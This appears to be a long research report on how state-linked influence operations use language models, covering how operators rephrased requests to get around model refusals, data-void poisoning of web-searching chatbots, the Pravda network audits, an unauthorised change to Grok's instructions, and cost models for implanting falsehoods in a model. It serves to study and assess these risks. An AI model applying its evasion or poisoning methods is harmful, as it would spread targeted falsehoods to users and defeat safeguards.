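The institute also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. Brandt adds in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that, according to Meta, the operators tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic hosting sites. So the operation did use fabricated research, but surrounded it with real scholarship that made the institute look credible.

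### What the models refused

The published cases include several refusals, but the operators usually found another way to do much the same thing.

Claude refused to help the Central African operator name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the staff-scoring system, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept them. The company behind the Malaysian platform negotiated milder wording after Claude identified one of its dossiers as material for political defamation.

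OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused in mid-October 2025. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

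The campaign went ahead despite the refusal and seems to have failed for other reasons. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views and a cartoon with 108, while most of the other posts drew no engagement. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. This evidence is probably incomplete, but the campaign had a message and enough material to post, so its problem was evidently distribution.

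In June, OpenAI reported that its models had refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. An operator had also asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor online opinion. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data, but none on collecting it for surveillance.

In these cases, models usually refused requests because they would harm particular people, and seldom because the text would be untrue. Claude, for example, wrote 300 invented stories for the Bangladeshi operator. A method that made models less likely to refuse could therefore have saved some operators effort, but general induction doesn't make refusals less likely. The cases don't show how often models refuse such requests, because the companies don't publish how many similar requests their models accepted or refused.

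### How far the operations spread

One batch of tweets in OpenAI's February report allows an unusually clean comparison of reach. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

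Differences in writing quality could hardly explain such a large gap, though six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed. OpenAI attributes the gap mainly to how many followers each account had. An operator who wanted more readers would have gained more from a popular account than from any change to the model.

OpenAI's later cases show a similar pattern. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers one Russian operation and one Iranian one. The table gives its ratings for operations from February to October.

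| Operation and month of report | Main use of ChatGPT | Breakout Scale category |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina (February) | Articles, translations and comments | Low Four |
| Pro-Russian articles for African readers (February) | Long articles and social media posts | Low Four |
| Rybar (February) | Posts, comments and translations | High Three |
| Two campaigns on American technology policy (June) | Short comments and images | One |
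| International Burke Institute (August) | Promotional posts | Low Three |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America (October) | Internal reports | Five |
| Iranian network of invented journalists (October) | Editing articles and pitching them to editors; writing comments | Four for articles, Two for comments |

The operations in Category Four got their articles into real news outlets. The operator behind the African articles published many of them under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that he exists. News websites gave the articles a reach that the operation's own Facebook pages lacked. One page had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none.

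Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which few people liked, viewed or answered. The articles received a Category Four rating and the comments a Category Two, although the operators used the same company's models for both.

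Good writing probably did help get the articles published. Darren Linvill, who studies media manipulation at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). But this gives operators a reason to want a model that also gets the background right, because an editor who spots a mistake may reject the article. Publication also doesn't mean that many people read an article. The stories often drew few comments or reactions, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

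The Social Research Center, a Russian front organisation, was the first operation OpenAI had rated Category Five. It employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians and who seem to have written most of its original material. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to unspecified superiors. They presumably wanted those reports to be well written, whether or not the reports were honest.

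Antoniuk adds that they also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Johnson describes one recording from May 2026, during protests against the Bolivian government. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. Like a false closing time for a polling station, the claim was simple, specific and urgent, and the people behind it had to choose it to suit the moment.

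Another fake, an email supposedly from education officials in Lima, told schools to hold events about Ukraine and to mention the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Bot Mutiny reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. That reaction probably contributed to the high rating, since Category Five requires prominent people to amplify an operation.

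An official denial shows that a claim spread widely enough to worry someone, but it may also persuade people that the claim is false. OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so it did not assume their reports of success were true.

The five earlier operations covered in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* scored lower, with none above Category Two. Better models may not be the reason for the higher ratings in 2026. AI made parts of the work easier, but OpenAI, which has now exposed 30 covert operations, links greater reach to placement in real media and said that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The ratings also don't establish a trend, because a company's choice of which cases to publish can change from year to year.

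### More text, but not always better text

Investigators outside the AI companies start from the posts and websites that an operation leaves behind. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) did this for Graphika, a company that investigates online influence campaigns. They reviewed operations linked to Russia, China and other sources, and found that AI had helped the operations produce more content faster, but the quality stayed low. The operations still had trouble reaching genuine audiences, by public measures of engagement.

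Many of the faults investigators found came from carelessness. A Chinese network with 11 websites and 16 social media accounts republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN as if they came from independent outlets, but some of its images still showed the CGTN logo. Its summaries were flowery and full of emojis. A Russian network known as CopyCop left its instructions to the language model in some published articles. Other operations used stiff synthetic presenters whose lips did not match their words.

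Operators could have fixed most of this with a better model or ten minutes of editing. Many did not, which suggests that they valued volume over credibility, perhaps because their pay or evaluation depended on output.

An operation can also collect many views without attracting much real interest. A pro-Chinese network of at least 30 YouTube channels had published more than 4,500 videos by 2023 and collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged that it had failed to attract organic engagement. Investigators do not always agree on such judgements. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe engagement with CopyCop's posts as minimal, but they also cite the French government agency VIGINUM, which found that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both findings can be true if news outlets or well-known people repeat a story whose original post got little engagement.

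After the many elections of 2024, Meta concluded that AI's effect on influence campaigns had been modest and limited in scope, and the Graphika review reached a similar view a year later. DiResta (2026) sees a larger role for AI, arguing in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns. Both views can be right, because hurried operators may publish worse text than a model can write, and because models improved between late 2025 and late 2026. But DiResta, too, considers it unresolved whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

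The persuasion experiments don't settle that question, because they measure people who have already started reading or talking. Records of real operations show views, articles and sometimes official denials, but not what readers believed before and after, or what they would have believed without the operation.

### Operators with their own models

Some operators run open models themselves. The user connected to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish status reports that mentioned locally run models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The reports also mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, including forging documents, impersonating American officials and filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts removed.

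OpenAI's account does not establish why these operators chose local models. Secrecy is an obvious reason, and fewer refusals may be another, since DeepSeek's open models rarely refused in the medical test described earlier. Operators do not need a model that is wrong about the world for either purpose. To forge a convincing letter from an American official, for instance, they need to get the office, title and procedure right.

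Some Chinese operators still preferred American models. Those in the June report got around OpenAI's ban on access from China to use ChatGPT, although capable Chinese models were available to them. OpenAI could not determine why. The operators may have wanted more natural English or used the tool they knew, but avoiding refusals and surveillance by an American company can't have been their only concern.

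CopyCop would have different reasons to run or modify its own model. Investigators link it to Russian military intelligence, and in 2025 it set up more than 200 websites, many of which impersonate news outlets and political organisations. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say it uses language models to copy, translate and edit articles from mainstream media. CopyCop would want a model that rarely refuses and reliably favours Russia's position. It would also want accurate translations, because the real news in the articles makes the sites look like news sites.

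The consultancy Pamir Consulting alleges that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, has links to the Chinese military. In leaked documents, GoLaxy claims to use AI to collect data, identify user profiles and write messages tailored to them. Such a system would need accurate information about the people it targeted. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign as sophisticated as the documents suggest, and the claims may partly be sales talk.

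Operators who modify a model could train it to refuse less, to favour one side or to treat particular falsehoods as true. Operators in the known cases would have had plenty of reasons to reduce refusals. A built-in slant would save some typing, but operators already store talking points in files and reuse them for hundreds of sessions. A built-in falsehood might have helped the group that impersonated the activist, but the group could also have put its version of events in an ordinary model's prompt.

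Nothing that the operators in these cases asked for required a published method for making models confidently wrong. They wanted invented, slanted or translated text, and ordinary models supplied it. Some attackers clearly do look for published tools. Anthropic found that hackers of every kind had adopted ways of working that anyone can reproduce by downloading freely available software. In OpenAI's February report, a self-described novice programmer, probably in China, asked for simple instructions to install a public face-swapping program. But these tools were finished products that did something the attackers wanted, while a research paper on making models less accurate isn't a finished product and doesn't do something they wanted.

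Operators can also learn from each other instead of from researchers. One operator in Anthropic's cases was building a course on running influence operations with AI. Students would learn tested methods from someone who shares their aims, which would probably help them more than a paper written to improve a model's factual accuracy.

### What investigators cannot see

An AI company sees what its own users type, but not what they do with other companies' models. The operator who wrote as Dr Godsin also experimented with Google's Gemini. OpenAI finds that operators may use different models for different parts of their work, so an operation that looks simple in one company's records may have done more sophisticated work with another company's model.

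Anthropic can't directly see what happens to an operation's content after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public posts, other companies' data and press reports. A social media platform can see a post spread but doesn't know which model wrote it or what the operator asked for. A joint investigation can combine these kinds of evidence, as when Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the African operation.

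Companies also choose which cases to report. They may prefer novel or alarming ones, and they have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. Outside investigators find careless operations more easily, so the poor quality that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy observed may be partly due to careful operations going undetected. A low Breakout rating can also mean that a company intervened early. Anthropic disrupted the French agency's network before it could build an authentic audience, so the network's Category Two rating doesn't show how far it might have spread.

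Models that operators run themselves are the largest gap for the question of induction methods. An operator who fine-tunes or steers a downloaded model leaves no record with an AI company, so the companies' reports would probably not mention it whether it happened or not. One way to weigh an absence of evidence is to compare how likely it would be in each case:

*strength of evidence = P(no trace if nobody uses the methods) ÷ P(no trace if somebody does)*

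If nobody uses the methods, the probability that company reports show no trace of them is 1. If somebody does, and the reports had a 5% chance of revealing it, that probability would be 0.95. The ratio of the two would be about 1.05, so finding no trace should hardly change anyone's mind. With a 90% chance of revealing it, the ratio would be 10, and finding no trace would be strong evidence that nobody uses the methods. These percentages are invented, but for models run on private computers the true chance is surely closer to 5%.

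The reports are much better evidence of what operators can do without the published methods. Operators got invented stories, slanted articles and confident wording from ordinary models by asking for them. Others may have needs that ordinary models don't meet, but investigators would have to learn about those operators from leaked documents, seized computers or the operators' own mistakes. OpenAI learned of the locally run Chinese models in the Takaichi case because someone used ChatGPT to tidy up the operation's status reports.

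## When widely used chatbots repeat planted falsehoods

Some propagandists also publish text for chatbots to read, rather than only using chatbots to write for people as in those cases. They hope that a model people trust will repeat their claims. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes him as evidence of a deliberate strategy. An attacker using this strategy controls some of the pages a model might read, but not the model or its instructions.

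### Two routes into an answer

A false page can reach a chatbot's answer through training data or through live search. In the first case, automated programs called crawlers copy the page into an archive, and developers filter the archive and train a model on what is left. This can take a year or more, and the attacker can't be sure the page will survive. In live search, the chatbot looks for pages after the user asks a question and writes its answer from what it finds, so a page published yesterday can affect an answer today without any change to the model's weights. A developer can block a site from search results immediately, but removing its claims from a trained model is much harder, as DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out.

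Chatbots are most vulnerable to planted falsehoods in data voids, which are topics with few or no reliable pages. A false claim about who won a presidential election competes with thousands of accurate pages, but a false closing time for the Mill Street polling station might compete only with a notice on the council's website. Someone using a search engine would at least see that the results were a few odd blogs, but a chatbot turns them into one fluent answer.

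In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how little an attacker needs to publish. They invented 56 harmless claims on subjects with almost no coverage, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red, and put one page about each online. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The chatbots used or cited the planted page in 31% of answers, and nearly always did both. Only 26.8% of the content they used or cited came with a warning. Wording the questions sceptically made little difference.

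The 31% includes answers that cited a page but cast doubt on it, so fewer than 31% of the answers would have misled anyone. Excluding the least visible websites raised the rate to 42.3%, which implies that pages on those sites hardly ever appeared. The questions also contained the planted terms, because Guerra and colleagues assumed that somebody had already persuaded the user to look them up. A real attacker would first have to reach that user through a forum, a group chat or a social media post, and most of the operations described earlier had difficulty reaching people.

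### What the Global Disinformation Index counted

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, a brief published in October 2026 by the British non-profit company Global Disinformation Index, reports much higher rates. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers to questions about false or contested claims. Claude repeated a claim from Kremlin-directed or aligned sites in 70% of its answers, and Mistral in 71%.

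The researchers built their questions from known data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. The 70% therefore describes the models where they are weakest and doesn't measure how often ordinary users come across such claims. The researchers also put one of the questions to Mistral eight times. If they repeated every question that often, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions.

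That question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the brief, it had not. One of Mistral's answers was an unqualified yes that cited Russia's defence ministry. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Both answers count as repeating the claim. In another of its eight answers, Mistral found no evidence that Russia had taken the village.

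The brief later separates these kinds of answer, and the two models then look quite different. The last row of the table is calculated from the rows above it.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, answers that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of those, answers that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Answers that presented it as true, as a share of all 128 | about 20% | about 34% |

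A propagandist wants the answers in the last row. Rates of one in five or one in three are still high, but much lower than seven in ten.

The researchers also tried a remedy: blocking Claude from retrieving pages from 191 listed sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for one with it. Yet Claude agreed with the claims about as often as before (10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other). The numbers are too small to rule out a benefit. They are also consistent with the claims having already spread to sites that weren't on the list.

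### Why audits of the Pravda network disagree

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes it as several hundred websites that collect pro-Kremlin material and machine-translate it for readers in more than eighty countries and regions. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 48.2% of the answers debunked the story and 18.2% were inconclusive.

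A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a far lower figure. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Of the answers, 34 cited Pravda sites, and four of those used them to support a falsehood.

The choice of questions explains part of the gap, but probably only a small part. Three of the 13 questions were about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. Even if all 21 bad answers came from the other ten questions, their rate would be 21 out of 320, or under 7%.

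The wording of the question probably matters more. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", which assumes that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. He had not, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact, according to the AI Incident Database. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no Pravda citations for that question. In a later audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, chatbots cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media in about 25% of answers to manipulative questions and just over 10% of answers to neutral ones, according to the Odessa Journal.

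Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But the breakdown in The Decoder lists debunked stories separately, so the objection may apply only to borderline answers. NewsGuard published neither its full set of questions nor its coding rules, so this is hard to settle. Timing may also have affected the results, because by April the chatbots could have been finding NewsGuard's own report, which was a reliable source on several of the stories.

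For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran and asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR didn't give credit for muddled answers, such as one in which Meta AI attributed a fake story to a real French magazine and didn't raise doubts until six paragraphs down.

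NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, giving its audit a baseline that the others lack. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. So planted pages can mislead chatbot users, but many of those users would have done no better with a search engine.

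### Sources that are not hidden

Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets data voids, since it translates pro-Kremlin stories in bulk whether or not Western media cover them. Its sites seem to turn up mainly when a question happens to match an obscure story. DFRLab thinks the network is almost certainly intended to influence models, and that may be true even if the network isn't very good at it.

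A much larger study also found little sign of the network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about that year's Latvian parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly.

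These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which doesn't fit the data-void explanation. But the study counted citations, and the answers were generally factual. Data voids may explain why a chatbot states a falsehood, but which outlets it cites depends more on the language of the question. Exposure also didn't rise as the election approached, so the researchers attributed the pattern to how the assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign.

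### What has reached training data

The training route is harder to observe, because most developers don't publish their data. DFRLab found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on, held 37 articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later. That is a tiny part of an archive that adds around two billion items a month, and some developers remove such pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, describes filtering out the Pravda network's domains.

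DFRLab tested whether propaganda had got into a finished model by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without chat training, the openings of known articles to continue. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model was too old to have been trained on most of the Pravda network's output. It did not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of Doppelgänger's sites.

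Even if a chatbot built on this model can recite RT's text, it might still tell a user that the claim is false. DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers is therefore stronger than its evidence.

There is better evidence that a government can shift a model's tone through training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026) that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in one open training dataset matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they trained Llama-2-13b further on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. For commercial models, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons.

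This influence comes from control of a country's press, which few attackers have. It also changes how favorably a model generally describes a government, without making the model state a particular falsehood the attacker has chosen.

### The person who writes the instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide is false. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

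xAI explained that at about 3:15 that morning somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's standing instructions. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that whoever made it had got round its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. Grok had told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. Chatbots are unreliable witnesses to their own workings, but this answer and xAI's statement both point to an instruction.

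Nobody needed to alter the model's weights or read a research paper to do this. A person with access to the instructions could change a widely used chatbot's answers overnight, with or without permission. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), and in July it removed another directive after Grok posted antisemitic material (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

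Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok brought up South Africa even in unrelated conversations. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents also sometimes brought up their implanted claim unprompted. An instruction that applied only when someone asked about South Africa might have lasted longer.

### Which published methods would help

An attacker who plants web pages needs to know how to get them found and cited, which papers on making models confidently wrong do not cover. Companies already sell that skill. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 that help clients appear in AI answers.

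Targeted induction could help someone who can alter a model that other people use, such as a rogue employee, or someone who offers an altered copy for download, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration. For an employee, adding an instruction is easier than changing the model's weights, but colleagues can read the instruction and delete it. After the May incident, xAI also promised to publish Grok's instructions so that outsiders could read them. Closer scrutiny of the instructions gives an insider more reason to hide a falsehood in the weights, where it is harder to find and remove.

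Nobody appears to have documented either kind of attack outside a demonstration. The nearest real case is probably models built under political control. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* finds that models from China differ from others in ways that market conditions and technical limits can't fully explain. But the study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the differences. Developers who train their own models don't need a published method for altering somebody else's.

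The lack of a documented case is stronger evidence that none exists for the big chatbots than for downloaded models. Journalists and researchers test the big chatbots constantly and can often trace a false answer to a web page or an instruction. Few people audit the many altered models on public download sites. The audits described here also test only for known falsehoods, so they would miss a new one.

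## Cost models of what an attacker gains

Investigators can't see what operators do with models on their own computers, but a cost model can estimate whether altering a language model would be worth the money. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2020 meeting about GPT-3. Some participants thought human writers might still be cheaper for propagandists than a language model, while others thought automation would cost far less. Participants agreed that somebody should study the question.

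### Writing posts by hand or with a model

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing short social media posts. Workers either write every post themselves or review a model's drafts and approve the usable ones. His calculation has five main variables:

- *w*, a worker's hourly wage
- *L*, the number of posts a worker can write in an hour
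- *α*, how many times faster a worker can review a draft than write a post
- *c*, the cost of generating one draft
- *p*, the share of drafts that are usable, if necessary after light editing.

A post written by hand costs *w* ÷ *L*. Using a model is cheaper when

(*w* ÷ *αL* + *c*) ÷ *p* < *w* ÷ *L*

The part in brackets is the cost of generating and reviewing one draft. Dividing it by *p* accounts for the drafts that workers reject. If only one draft in four is usable, each usable post costs as much as four drafts.

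Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports, nearly all about Russian operations. He assumed that reviewing is 2 to 10 times as fast as writing, based on studies of programmers who use AI to complete their code. At the midpoints of these ranges, writing a post by hand costs 36 cents, while generating a draft costs about 1 cent and reviewing it costs 6 cents. A usable post made with the model costs 9 cents if 75% of drafts are usable, 28 cents if 25% are, and 71 cents if 10% are. A general induction method that lowered the usable share to 10% would therefore make usable posts from the model about twice as expensive as posts written by hand.

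Because his ranges are wide, Musser also ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values. On average, the language model began to save money when 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. When 75% were usable, it cut the cost of a post by about two-thirds and saved around $3 million over ten million posts, though the interval for the savings runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

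He had less evidence about how many drafts are usable in practice. He relied partly on the GPT-3 propaganda experiment described earlier, in which 16 of 18 articles (89%) made the intended point. That is a weak test of whether propaganda is usable, as he acknowledges. But if an ordinary model already passes it most of the time, a modified one can't raise the pass rate by much.

### Cheaper models and expensive people

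Musser's prices are now out of date. He estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could write a post for about a quarter of a cent. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by the group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

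The rate at which prices fall varies a good deal. Roodman and Bye find that the decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics test and 3.23-fold for another. Epoch AI's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so they are only a rough guide to the price of propaganda.

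When Musser tested which variables drove his estimates, the cost of generation had little effect on any of them, because most of the money went on wages.

Estimates that leave out the cost of human review show much larger savings. Williams and colleagues put the cost of ten articles a day at about $4,500 a month for a traditional operation and $0.30 with Google's Gemini. That is a 15,000-fold difference, whereas the savings in Musser's model are at most about 70%. Williams and colleagues say their comparison is simplified and covers only generating the articles. An operator might come close to their figure by publishing everything unread, but not if people checked each article.

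### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Cheaper text doesn't necessarily mean more successful disinformation. The framework of Kapoor and colleagues is meant to stop analysts from jumping from one to the other. They designed it for open models, but its six steps also work for a published induction method:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would misuse the method, how, and with what resources. "A state agency wants a chatbot to repeat a false story about a referendum" is specific enough to assess, while "disinformation" is not.
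2. **Describe the existing risk.** This is the harm the same people can already do without the method, for example by giving an ordinary model a written instruction.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Platforms that remove fake accounts can do so whichever model wrote the posts.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst asks what the method adds, given the existing risk and defences. If the comparison is with a closed model, the analyst has to check how well that model's safeguards work instead of assuming that they do.
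5. **Consider how easily new defences could follow.** Someone who downloads a model might compare it with the original, for instance.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Stricter refusals or cheaper models could change the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues found Musser's disinformation study incomplete. They said it stated the threat and its assumptions clearly, but did not analyse how well existing defences work or show that the cheaper content would be effective. They also objected that it left out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining fake accounts, which they thought would probably exceed the cost of writing. Musser had said the same about some operations and deliberately limited his study to content, so the omission limits what his results can show but does not make them wrong.

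The framework doesn't weigh a publication's risks against its benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't produce a number, so combining it with a cost calculation helps.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. The cost of a usable item is

*(generation + review) ÷ usable share + set-up cost ÷ number of usable items*

Suppose that generating an article costs $0.01 and reviewing it costs $0.50, which is six minutes' work at $5 an hour. The operator wants to spread one chosen story and can use an ordinary model instructed to write it, a model that general induction has made error-prone, or a model with the story implanted at a cost of $2,000.

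| Model | Usable share | Cost per usable item, before set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | $0.64 |
| Generally error-prone | 10% | $5.10 |
| Implanted falsehood | 85% | $0.60 |

Even if altering it is free, the error-prone model costs eight times as much as the ordinary one, so it isn't worthwhile for a campaign of any size. The 10% success rate assumed for it is higher than the rate in the Mill Street example, where only three of the weakened model's 40 posts (7.5%) gave the closing time that the consultant wanted.

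The implanted model saves 3.75 cents an item, so the operator recovers the set-up cost after

2,000 ÷ 0.0375 ≈ 53,000 items

This is the value of the method itself, and publishing it may be worth less. If the operator could work out the same method alone for $10,000, publication saves at most $8,000, however large the campaign is. An operator planning more than about 267,000 items would have spent the $10,000 anyway. A campaign of 100,000 items wouldn't justify that expense, so its gain from publication is the $3,750 saved on articles minus the $2,000 set-up cost, or $1,750.

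### Refusals, review and distribution

If refusals cut the usable share of the ordinary model's output from 80% to 40%, each usable item from that model costs $1.28, and the implanted model pays for itself after about 3,000 items instead of 53,000.

However, that calculation charges as much for reviewing a refusal as for reviewing an article. If a worker can dismiss refusals at no cost, the operator needs 2.5 requests for each usable article but has to review only 1.25 articles:

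(2.5 × $0.01) + (1.25 × $0.50) = $0.65

The implanted model would then need to produce about 40,000 items to pay for itself. The real figure is probably in between, since workers may spend time rewording requests or replacing banned accounts. Some open models rarely refused in the tests described earlier, so an operator could also switch to one of those and avoid most of the extra cost.

Musser reached a similar conclusion about companies that monitor their users. If the only alternative was writing by hand, a company would need about a 4% chance of detecting misuse in each draft to make operators give up a model with 75% usable output. But if an open model worked 90% as well, operators would switch to it before monitoring added $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

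Review makes up almost all of the $0.51 spent on each draft. If generation became free, the ordinary model's cost per usable item would fall by only about a cent. But if another model could review each draft for one cent, that cost would fall from 64 cents to 2.5 cents. The implanted model would cost about 2.4 cents per usable item, so its slightly higher usable share would save almost nothing, and the operator would need 1.36 million items to recover the $2,000.

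Including distribution costs makes the saving an even smaller share of the total. Suppose accounts and placement cost $5 an item. The operator then pays $5.64 an item with the ordinary model and $5.60 with the implanted one, a saving of 0.7%. The break-even point is still 53,000 items, because both options include the extra $5, but the operator would have spent about $300,000 by the time it recovered $2,000.

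*Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates the computing power an AI model would need to reproduce past disinformation campaigns. Because it treats a campaign as a series of generated posts, the estimate can show whether an attacker's computer could produce the text, but not whether the attacker could get anyone to read it.

### Where the calculation could mislead

**Novices.** The fixed set-up cost of $2,000 is for an operator who can already alter a model. If a novice had to pay a specialist $20,000, the break-even point would rise to about 533,000 items. A paper that describes a method wouldn't lower that cost much, but a ready-made altered model might remove most of it. Musser notes that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and suspects that ease of use matters more to propagandists than capability. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues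 (2023) point out in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that AI-generated profile pictures became common once websites offered them to anyone.

An ordinary model may write badly in a language with few speakers, and reviewers who speak it may be hard to find. If only 30% of the model's articles are usable, each usable article costs $1.70. Raising the share to 70% would cut that to $0.73, so a $2,000 investment in the improvement would pay for itself after about 2,100 usable articles. The case for modifying a model is much stronger here, but the operator would be teaching it the language rather than falsehoods. An induction method would help only if the ordinary model's articles were unusable because they kept contradicting the story.

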